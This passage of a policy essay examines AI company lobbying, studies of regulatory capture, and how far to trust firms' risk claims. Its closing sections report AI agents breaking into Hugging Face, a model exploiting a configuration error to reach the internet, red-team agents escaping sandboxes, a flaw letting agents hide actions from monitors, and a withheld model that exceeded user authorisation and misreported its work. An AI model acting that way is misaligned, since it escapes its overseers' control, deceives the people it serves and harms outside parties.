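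OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules on 9 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that the request included evaluations a model must pass before release. OpenAI had opposed similar pre-release safeguards in SB 1047, though it had always said that such rules belonged at the federal level. It promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. It also admitted that it had not previously endorsed some of the California bills it now backed. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities.

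Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not endorse a particular federal bill. The details that would determine the rules' cost, such as capability thresholds and the powers of outside evaluators, were still undecided. A company can support mandatory rules in general and later oppose every version Congress writes.

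The midterm elections have since weakened the case for a ceiling, because Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the FRONTIER Act into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December and that Trahan might go ahead without him. For now, no federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models or overrides the state laws that do.

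### Sincere preference or delay?

Companies have good reasons to prefer federal rules. A dangerous model can cause harm across state borders, and federal agencies have classified knowledge about weapons that California lacks. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the bipartisan National Governors Association also wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks, but it wants states to keep control over how AI is used in fields they already regulate.

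State laws can also conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers mentioned laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. A company cannot satisfy two such rules by following the stricter one. The frontier safety laws in California and New York do not conflict in this way, since a developer that reports every incident within 24 hours meets both states' deadlines.

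The industry's figures exaggerate the patchwork of state laws facing frontier developers. OpenAI (2025) warned of "some subset of the 1,000" bills then before state legislatures. The CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills that year, but only 131 became law, and most of those did not concern frontier safety. The CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About 94 per cent of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

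Critics see a preference for federal rules as a way to delay regulation, because opposing a state law has an immediate effect and supporting a federal one does not. In August 2024, OpenAI told California to wait for federal rules. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a law. Without state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, no American law would require OpenAI to publish a safety framework. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to even a three-year pause on state laws, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

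A company's actions while Congress is deadlocked are therefore better evidence than its stated preference. Anthropic also says it prefers federal rules, but it supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium. OpenAI began to act similarly only after SB 53 became law. It now calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was not fully persuaded. He pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

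The positions below mostly follow each company's commercial interest, but some would have cost it money or obliged it to disclose more.

| Company | Law | Position | Commercial interest served or harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act | Asked for lighter treatment of general-purpose systems | Served: fewer duties |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | EU Code of Practice | Signed | Mixed: new duties, but a simpler way to comply |
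| Meta | EU Code of Practice | Refused to sign | Mostly served: fewer commitments, but closer scrutiny under the Act |
| xAI | EU Code of Practice | Signed only the safety chapter | Served: no commitments on copyright |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Mixed: fewer controls, but possible liability |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposed | Served: no audits or added liability |
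| Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed | Served: protected its open models |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed before passage | Mixed: small cost, and rivals must disclose too |
| OpenAI | SB 53 | Sought other routes to compliance in 2025; asked for a stricter law in 2026 | Served in 2025; harmed in 2026 by wider disclosure |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | RAISE Act | Welcomed the softened version | Mixed: some new duties, but no ban on release |
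| xAI | Colorado AI Act | Sued | Served: fewer duties on discrimination |
| Google, Meta | 2025 moratorium | Lobbied for it | Served: no state rules for ten years |
| Anthropic | 2025 moratorium | Opposed | Mostly harmed: state rules could raise its costs |
| OpenAI | Federal rules, 2026 | Asked for mandatory testing and reporting | Mixed: higher costs, but rivals would face the same rules |

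## Have AI companies captured the regulation of AI?

AI companies have a great deal of influence over AI policy, but the research so far does not show that they have captured it. Capture also requires harm to the public, which researchers have documented much less thoroughly than the industry's influence.

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture disagree about what the companies want. Some say the companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Others say the companies weaken the rules to protect their profits.

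### Two opposite accusations

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, described his fear of the technology the company was building. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

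Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them. He also pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, spares companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. But most of Anthropic's start-up customers build products with Claude and do not train rival models, so the company could still gain from rules that kept out new developers while those customers prospered.

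Sacks had his own interests, having co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those that serve the interests of the companies and investors making them. Sacks's interests are a reason to check his claims, as with Anthropic, but they do not make him wrong.

Most academic critics make the opposite accusation, that the companies want too little regulation. The table shows what evidence would support each.

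| Evidence | Strict rules to shut out rivals | Weak rules to protect profit |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to lawmakers | Licences or costly duties that also apply to small developers | Exemptions, delays and lighter duties |
| Internal documents | Executives doubt the dangers they describe in public | Executives know of dangers they play down in public |
| Effects of the law | Fewer new developers, higher prices, little added safety | Harm that a stricter rule would have prevented at reasonable cost |

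AI companies are accused both of seeking rules that hinder competitors and of weakening rules that would bind themselves. Both accusations could be true, whether of different companies or of the same one. In 2023 OpenAI asked the US Senate to require licences for very powerful future systems, after asking the EU for lighter treatment of the general-purpose models it was already selling. If both requests had been granted, a new competitor might have needed a licence to catch up with OpenAI, while OpenAI's existing products would have faced few new duties.

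### Do strict rules keep out small rivals?

Sacks's accusation rests on sound economics. Vipra and Korinek explain in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that much of the cost of complying with regulation is fixed, so large companies can bear it more easily. If a law cost every developer $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and reports, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to spend half of it on compliance. Anthropic would spend less than 0.01 per cent of its annual revenue, at the pace of its latest reported quarter.

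When the heads of OpenAI and Google called for more regulation in 2023, Vipra and Korinek warned that it could cement the two companies' position, whatever the executives intended. Google's chief executive had praised the EU's data protection law as a model for AI. Some analysts believed that this law had helped large technology companies, because they could afford to comply and smaller ones struggled. Vipra and Korinek's warning went against the interests of Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, all disclosed donors to the Brookings Institution, which published their paper.

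However, the American laws on frontier AI largely avoid the problem by exempting small developers. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's final law sets a similar threshold. For a company with that much revenue, the $5 million in the example would be 1 per cent. Smaller companies that train very large models still have some duties in California, such as reporting serious incidents, but they do not have to publish a safety framework. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and still be exempt from the main requirements until its revenue passed the threshold.

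The EU AI Act's strictest duties for models depend mainly on how much computing a developer used to train them, so they could apply to a company with few customers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that fixed thresholds based on a model's characteristics cover more and more developers over time, because "today's frontier is tomorrow's old news". If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $40 million today would cost $5 million in six years. Small companies could then afford to train models above the threshold, whereas a threshold based on revenue would still exempt them.

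Ball, who later helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan, does not advocate a powerful AI regulator. He accepts that regulated companies often shape rules to suit themselves, but argues that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" against competitors in recent decades. He thinks large firms have more often exploited existing rules, as Amazon did when it grew without triggering American competition law.

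This counts against Sacks, but Ball makes the point in one sentence, with one example. OpenAI's proposal for licences, which Congress never adopted, was exactly the kind of barrier that Ball says technology companies rarely seek, so the industry's habits may also have changed.

Regulation is also a small barrier compared with the cost of building a frontier model. Vipra and Korinek expected a few companies to dominate the most advanced models even without regulation, because training is so expensive and chips and researchers are scarce. An economist told Wei and colleagues in 2024 that the idea of using regulation to keep out competitors "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another interviewee's reason was that AI developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, but this no longer holds, because Anthropic and OpenAI now have very large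 revenues to protect.

Some rules could shut out competitors of any size because of how they distribute their models. Anthropic can watch for dangerous requests because people use Claude through its servers. Ball notes that such monitoring is often infeasible for a developer whose model anyone can download and run. A law requiring this monitoring could therefore remove many open models from the market, including models from companies as large as Meta. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information and report incidents, which developers of open models can also do.

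Anthropic's record on legislation does not fit Sacks's accusation well. When it sought changes to SB 1047, Anthropic asked California to drop a proposed new regulator and most penalties that would apply before a catastrophe occurred. A company that wanted to burden newcomers would have had little reason to ask for that. The companies most affected by SB 53 were established rivals such as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

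A former congressional staff member described a more plausible commercial motive to Wei and colleagues. Large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs and their competitors have to meet the same standard. SB 53 fits this description, since it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and Anthropic already did. But if publishing a framework makes AI safer, the public also gains when every large developer has to do it.

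OpenAI's recent proposals will be a better test of Sacks's theory than SB 53, because mandatory evaluations before release would cost more than disclosure. The theory would gain support if OpenAI insisted that small developers pass the same evaluations regardless of how dangerous their models were, and lose some if it accepted exemptions for models that pose little danger.

### What policy experts have seen

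Wei and colleagues give the most detailed account of how AI companies influence American policy. In 17 interviews, they asked specialists which channels of influence mattered most. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and campaign groups. The table gives the counts from the text of their paper.

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
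|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win an "AI arms race" |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Paying for laboratories and research centres |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details about training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to famous chief executives |
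| Donations and gifts | 4 | Investors promising to fund sympathetic candidates |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 | Stalling a committee that writes technical standards |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 | Many industry comments on a federal guide to AI risk |
| Private threats | 0 | None |

Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often. It can be subtle, because a company can change which problems officials discuss without asking for anything. One AI ethics researcher said that companies focus attention on text and images, so officials pay less attention to policing, military use and surveillance. When someone raises these uses, the companies say that whoever deploys the model should deal with them. Other interviewees thought that companies' voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's safety framework, had "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this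 is not always harmful, since a voluntary practice may be a good one.

Companies also like to argue about technical details. One interviewee compared this to debating strategy with an army that has all the statistics. A campaign group that wants to discuss whether police should use AI at all may find itself in a meeting about error rates, which the company knows far more about. But officials who ignore error rates will write bad rules, so a meeting like this can inform them even if it also narrows their choices.

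The interviewees disagreed about how much it matters that people move between government and industry. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had criticized technology companies. He later joined the French developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped the company. Another interviewee recalled that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's private forums on AI. This is suggestive, but the interviewee did not show that the aide had arranged it.

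Academic critics may have ties to the companies too. At a leading conference on fairness in AI, one researcher asked a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence whether they had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Companies can benefit from such ties without changing anyone's mind, by giving money and publicity to researchers who already agree with them.

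Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. The interviewees were therefore much more worried about what academic critics allege than about what Sacks alleged. Most did not think the companies had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues agreed that it was too early to judge while the debates were still going on.

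These counts show how many specialists considered a channel important, not how much it changed policy. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. They found some interviewees through people they knew and did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Employees might have defended the companies, but they might also have described lobbying that outsiders never see.

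The interviews also predate the industry's election networks and OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics. Donations and threats would probably come up more often today.

### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to record the industry's methods more systematically. It lists 27 "capture mechanisms" drawn from news reports and earlier research on AI, tobacco, oil and drug companies, and groups them into five categories.

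| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | Officials who take industry jobs or own shares in companies they regulate |
| Market influence | Using a dominant position to set industry standards |
| Elusion of law | Ignoring or misinterpreting existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Influence over knowledge and debate | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its harms |

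The researchers then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments to justify industry influence. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

The meaning of the total depends partly on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew the first 25 at random from 100 articles that members of their group had collected while discussing regulatory capture. All 25 contained at least one mechanism, as expected from a collection about capture, and they averaged 3.2 instances each.

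The other 75 came from a search for news about AI policy around four events: the summits on AI in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. From more than 24,000 results, the researchers kept only reports from Reuters, a news agency rated highly for reliability, then filtered them for relevance and took a sample. These articles averaged 2.3 instances each, and 11 had none.

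Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first 25 articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. It may be rare in Reuters' reports because most lobbying happens in private, or because Reuters concentrates on public announcements. Either way, the number of instances depends heavily on which articles someone reads. Birhane and colleagues obscure the difference between the two sets in a summary on their laboratory's website, where they describe all 100 articles as coming from the period around the four events.

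The readers also often disagreed about which mechanisms appeared in an article. Two members of the team labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. Exact agreement is difficult with 27 labels, but complete disagreement on about a third of the articles suggests that the categories leave a lot to personal judgement.

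The two readers then discussed each disagreement and left out any label they could not agree on. One reader, for example, had labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label. This process corrected mistakes, but the final count still depends on the judgement of a small team that already regarded capture as a serious problem.

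A broader difficulty is that many of the mechanisms can occur without changing any policy. For example, one of the most common was ignoring existing laws. Anthropic's use of pirated books would fit that category, but the company agreed to pay the authors, and a company that breaks a law and pays compensation has not captured the law. A company may also sponsor a conference or make exaggerated claims about its product without influencing any official.

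The study also has no comparison group. Campaign groups hold private meetings with officials, fund research and run advertisements too. Labelling articles about these groups, or about another industry, would have let readers judge whether AI companies behave unusually.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they also call the industry's power so corrosive that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their count of 249 instances does not support a conclusion that strong. Their laboratory receives grants from foundations such as MacArthur and Luminate. This does not discredit the work, but readers should know who funds research on capture, whatever it concludes. The study's main contribution is its list, which other researchers can use to look for particular kinds of influence.

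### Who gives regulators evidence

When a US federal agency plans a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider comments, which anyone can submit. Most comments are public, so they offer a rare chance to see what companies tell regulators in writing.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a November manuscript by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), used these comments to look for "information capture". The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses this term for when well-funded groups submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. If AI companies were doing this openly, their comments should contain more evidence than other commenters' do.

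The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments, near-identical letters from organised campaigns, and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They then used AI models to find and classify the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

Businesses cited less evidence than other organisations. In a comment of typical length, a business would cite about four sources, compared with more than nine for a university or campaign group. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual firms. Companies may leave the detailed legal argument to their associations, so reading only the companies' own comments would understate what the industry submits.

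Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of the 779 organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. Of these 38, only ten were businesses, while thirteen were civil-society organisations, nine were universities and six were trade associations. If repeated self-citation is a way of steering regulators, academics and the companies' critics use it too.

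About 40 per cent of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. These figures contradict the researchers' statement in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet gone through peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

The findings are evidence against one kind of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with references. They are weaker evidence about frontier companies in particular, because the business group includes every kind of firm that commented on AI. Citation counts also don't measure frontier companies' greatest advantage, which is internal test results that outsiders cannot supply or check.

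Citations also don't show what officials did with the evidence. Tran and colleagues could not test this, since many of the 40 requests had not led to a regulation. The research they describe on other subjects has mixed results. In earlier studies, businesses had more influence than other groups over final federal rules. In Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, agencies did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-funded groups in order to reject them, perhaps to protect themselves if someone later sued.

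### What senators heard

Companies can also influence lawmakers by giving them a way to think about a new technology. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages by theme and identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead because they carry American values.

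Her best example is about AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help to cure cancer, and admitted that its current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification. A lawmaker who thinks AI already cures cancer will be more reluctant to slow it down than one who thinks it might eventually do so.

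Her evidence about inevitability is weaker. She quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, telling senators that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase from Dally's testimony. He might have heard it from someone else in the industry, but it is also a common expression.

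Some of the most enthusiastic claims came from outside the companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. He had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, which shows that people can expect great benefits from AI without accepting the industry's case against regulation.

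Leach says the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and puts the figure at ten out of sixteen. Her own list has 21 witnesses, only eight of whom she places solely in the technology industry. Three of those eight ran companies that worked on deepfakes or synthetic voices and testified about election deepfakes. She lists Yoshua Bengio under both academia and industry, although he is one of the best-known scientists calling for tighter control of AI. The last hearing featured former insiders, including Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman.

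Leach worked alone, is openly critical of the industry and chose quotations to illustrate her themes. She did not count how often senators challenged the witnesses or examine whether the senators' views changed. In September 2023 the hearings' leaders, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed strict rules under which an independent body would license developers of advanced AI, though Congress did not enact them. The plan resembled what Altman had requested in May, which might support Sacks's argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry had persuaded senators not to regulate AI.

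### Why influence does not prove capture

These studies support the view that AI companies help shape what policymakers discuss, what information they have and which terms they use. The interviews are the strongest evidence, because people who had worked in Congress or dealt with legislators described how this happens. None of the studies compares an actual rule with the one lawmakers would have written without the companies' influence, or measures how the difference affected the public.

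That comparison is hard to make even in the best-documented cases. There is proof that Anthropic influenced SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill, so there was no outcome. The EU's Code of Practice lacks an assessment of discrimination, but there is no proof that a company caused the omission.

Tran and colleagues cite Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule that matches one group's wishes does not prove capture, because officials may have reached the same view independently. To show capture in SB 53, for example, a critic could start with its narrow definition of a reportable loss of control, which left out OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The critic would then have to show that companies got that definition into the law, that lawmakers would otherwise have chosen a broader one, and that the public was worse off as a result.

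It is similarly hard to tell whether capture explains the lack of federal law on frontier AI. Wei and colleagues list missing regulation as a possible result of capture, and several companies have lobbied against particular rules. But Congress often fails to pass laws, and its members have their own reasons for disagreeing about AI. Several of the largest technology companies also failed to get the moratorium on state AI laws that they sought in 2025.

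Other industries might also capture AI regulation, including through rules that AI companies dislike. Ball points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, which are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. They could press a regulator to require, for instance, that a licensed professional review AI's work. Such a rule might protect patients from a dangerous mistake, or it might mainly protect doctors' fees.

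There is currently better evidence that AI companies weaken rules than that they use strict rules to shut out small rivals. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules, and companies have repeatedly asked for lighter duties while lawmakers were drafting particular bills. Sacks's theory depends on laws that burden small developers, but the main American laws on frontier AI exempt them from most duties. Still, companies' requests for weaker rules show only what the companies wanted. Some of the rules they opposed may have been bad, and judging that requires evidence about the rules themselves.

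## How far should a company's claims about risk and policy be trusted?

Officials can judge a company's arguments on their merits, because an argument is equally good or bad whoever makes it. But when a company reports something only it can see, such as the result of an internal test, officials have to decide how far to believe it, so it matters what the company gains from being believed.

### Arguments and testimony

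In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic compared AI developers with laptop manufacturers. A legislator can assess that comparison without trusting the company. But if Anthropic tells her that a new model could not help a novice make a pathogen, she has to trust that the company ran the tests well and reported all the results.

Many arguments also rely partly on the company's word. OpenAI told California State Senator Scott Wiener that his bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and companies out of the state. Anyone can see why that would be bad for California, but it is harder for outsiders to judge whether it would happen, because OpenAI knows its own plans better than they do and benefits if legislators fear its departure. A useful test is to remove every premise that only the company can vouch for and see how well the rest supports the conclusion.

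A company's interests also affect which arguments officials hear. OpenAI and Meta can pay people to find every good objection to a bill, while the bill's supporters may have nobody to look for replies. Officials could then get a one-sided picture even if each objection is sound.

### What an uncheckable claim can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out economists' standard model of advice from an expert with a stake in the decision. The expert knows something that the decision-maker does not and sends a message. The decision-maker acts on it, and the result affects them both. Economists call the message "cheap talk" if nobody can check it and lying carries no penalty.

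Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, where every value is equally likely, and a regulator wants to match the strictness of the rules to the danger. The company always wants rules 10 points laxer than the regulator does. If the regulator believed whatever figure the company reported, a company whose model scored 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10, the company would subtract more, and the reported figures would soon be useless as a measure of danger.

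The regulator can still believe a vaguer message. Suppose the company says only whether the danger is below or above 70. The regulator sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". A company whose danger is 60 wants a strictness of 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85. A company whose danger is 80 wants 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35. Neither gains by lying, so the regulator can believe the message, but it learns much less than the company knows.

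The table shows how the most detailed believable message changes as the two sides' wishes move apart.

| Gap between what the company and the regulator want | Most ranges the company can credibly tell apart |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so the regulator learns nothing |

The result is the same if the company wants the regulator to overestimate the danger. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an expert who shares the listener's interests can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests can reveal nothing. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that people behave roughly as the model predicts, with messages becoming less informative as the participants' preferences diverged.

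Frontier companies fall between these extremes. No company wants its model to cause a pandemic, so companies' warnings about that risk deserve some trust. Their interests overlap less with the public's when they decide whether a model is ready to sell.

Companies have less room to mislead when outsiders can check their claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which a speaker can lie without penalty, with models in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. A test that an outside laboratory can repeat comes close to the second case. If officials know that a result exists, they can treat a refusal to publish it as bad news, which gives the company a reason to publish. But officials often do not know which tests a company ran. Most company statements fall between these two cases, since a false statement to investors or regulators can lead to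 a lawsuit.

### How much a warning should change an official's mind

A simple calculation shows why the speaker's interests matter. All the numbers in it are invented.

An official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a planned model will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack without help. The developer then warns that it will have this ability. This developer would give the warning 90 per cent of the time if it were true, but also 60 per cent of the time if it were false, because warnings attract attention and investment. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability, and the developer would warn about 270 of them. It would also warn about 420 of the 700 that lacked it. Only 270 of the 690 warnings would be true, so the official should raise her estimate from 30 to about 39 per cent.

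Now suppose the developer instead makes a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker's interests if people believe it. For example, it might tell a customer who is about to sign a large contract that the model is too dangerous to supply. Assume it would do this 50 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 models, the developer would make 150 true statements and 70 false ones, so the official's estimate should rise to about 68 per cent.

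The statement against interest is more persuasive than the ordinary warning, even though the developer makes it less often when the danger is real. A statement's persuasiveness depends on how much more likely the developer is to make it when it is true than when it is false. That ratio is five for the statement against interest and one and a half for the ordinary warning. US courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand evidence because the original speaker would be unlikely to have said it unless it were true.

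An official can learn more from a company's silence than from its warnings if the company usually warns. In the first example, the developer would say nothing about 30 of the dangerous models and 280 of the harmless ones. If no warning came, the official should lower her estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 30 to about 10 per cent.

The same warning from several companies may add little evidence. A warning from a second developer with the same habits would raise the official's estimate from 39 to about 49 per cent if that developer had reached its view independently, but the estimate should barely move if it warned only because the first had gained attention by doing so.

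### Are danger warnings against the companies' interests?

People who disagree about whether to believe frontier companies' warnings often disagree about how often the companies would give them if they were false.

Sceptics say a warning also works as an advertisement, because a model that could threaten humanity must be very capable. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) notes that both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight in June. A commentator in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny asked whether such calls are sincere or simply about economics.

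Anthropic's stock market listing gives the sceptics some support. Its prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but investors still bought the shares and the price rose on the first day (Direct Message News, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*, 2026). However, the shares might have sold for more without the warning.

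But warnings also bring political trouble. In October, Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan's *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026) reports that Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren quoted Anthropic's prospectus back to the company and sent it ten questions. She took the danger seriously and asked why Anthropic wanted public money to build the technology faster.

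Specific admissions are better evidence than general warnings. The warning that "AI could threaten humanity" applies to every company's products, and nobody can check it soon. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each organisation could check its own records and perhaps sue. OpenAI may have expected some of them to find out anyway, but the admission still goes much further against its own interests than a general warning does.

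Employees have also given warnings. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed Pacing the Frontier, a public statement by staff of frontier AI companies, according to a posted copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Anthropic employed 533 of them and OpenAI 330. Many probably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies' chief executives also called for slower development in September. Signing may therefore not have put staff at odds with their employers, although the 267 people who signed anonymously may have thought it did.

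Staff who criticise their own company take a greater risk. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at AI companies, according to the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні. Some feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety. Because they spoke anonymously, readers cannot tell how senior they were or whether they had other grievances.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said under his own name that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly", according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Giving up shares shortly before a stock market listing is strong evidence that he was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, since a sincere person can misjudge a danger.

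### Pauses and cancelled releases

An action can be more convincing than a statement if the company gives something up by taking it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied "costly signals", which it defines as statements or actions that would lose the sender money, reputation or political support if the sender backed down. It warns that outsiders can misread these signals, partly because companies may not see the potential losses as governments do.

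OpenAI took several actions in 2026 that slowed its own research. It paused some training in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also stopped using those models internally, so its researchers lost their best tools as well as training time. The pause lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

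OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its closed research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

A sceptic could reply that any sensible company would have paused. OpenAI's agents had already broken into one company, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and investigations. To use invented numbers again, suppose a company that cared about safety would have paused 95 per cent of the time and one that cared only about profit 70 per cent of the time. Someone who had put the chance that OpenAI cared about safety at 30 per cent should raise it to only 37 per cent.

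Eleven days is also only about 3 per cent of a year. OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this.

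OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because no outside victim forced the company to act. OpenAI had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or tell them accurately what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. OpenAI dropped the release shortly before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been most useful for publicity.

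The decision to hold back the model also has a commercial explanation. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that fails its tests, but not what it would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

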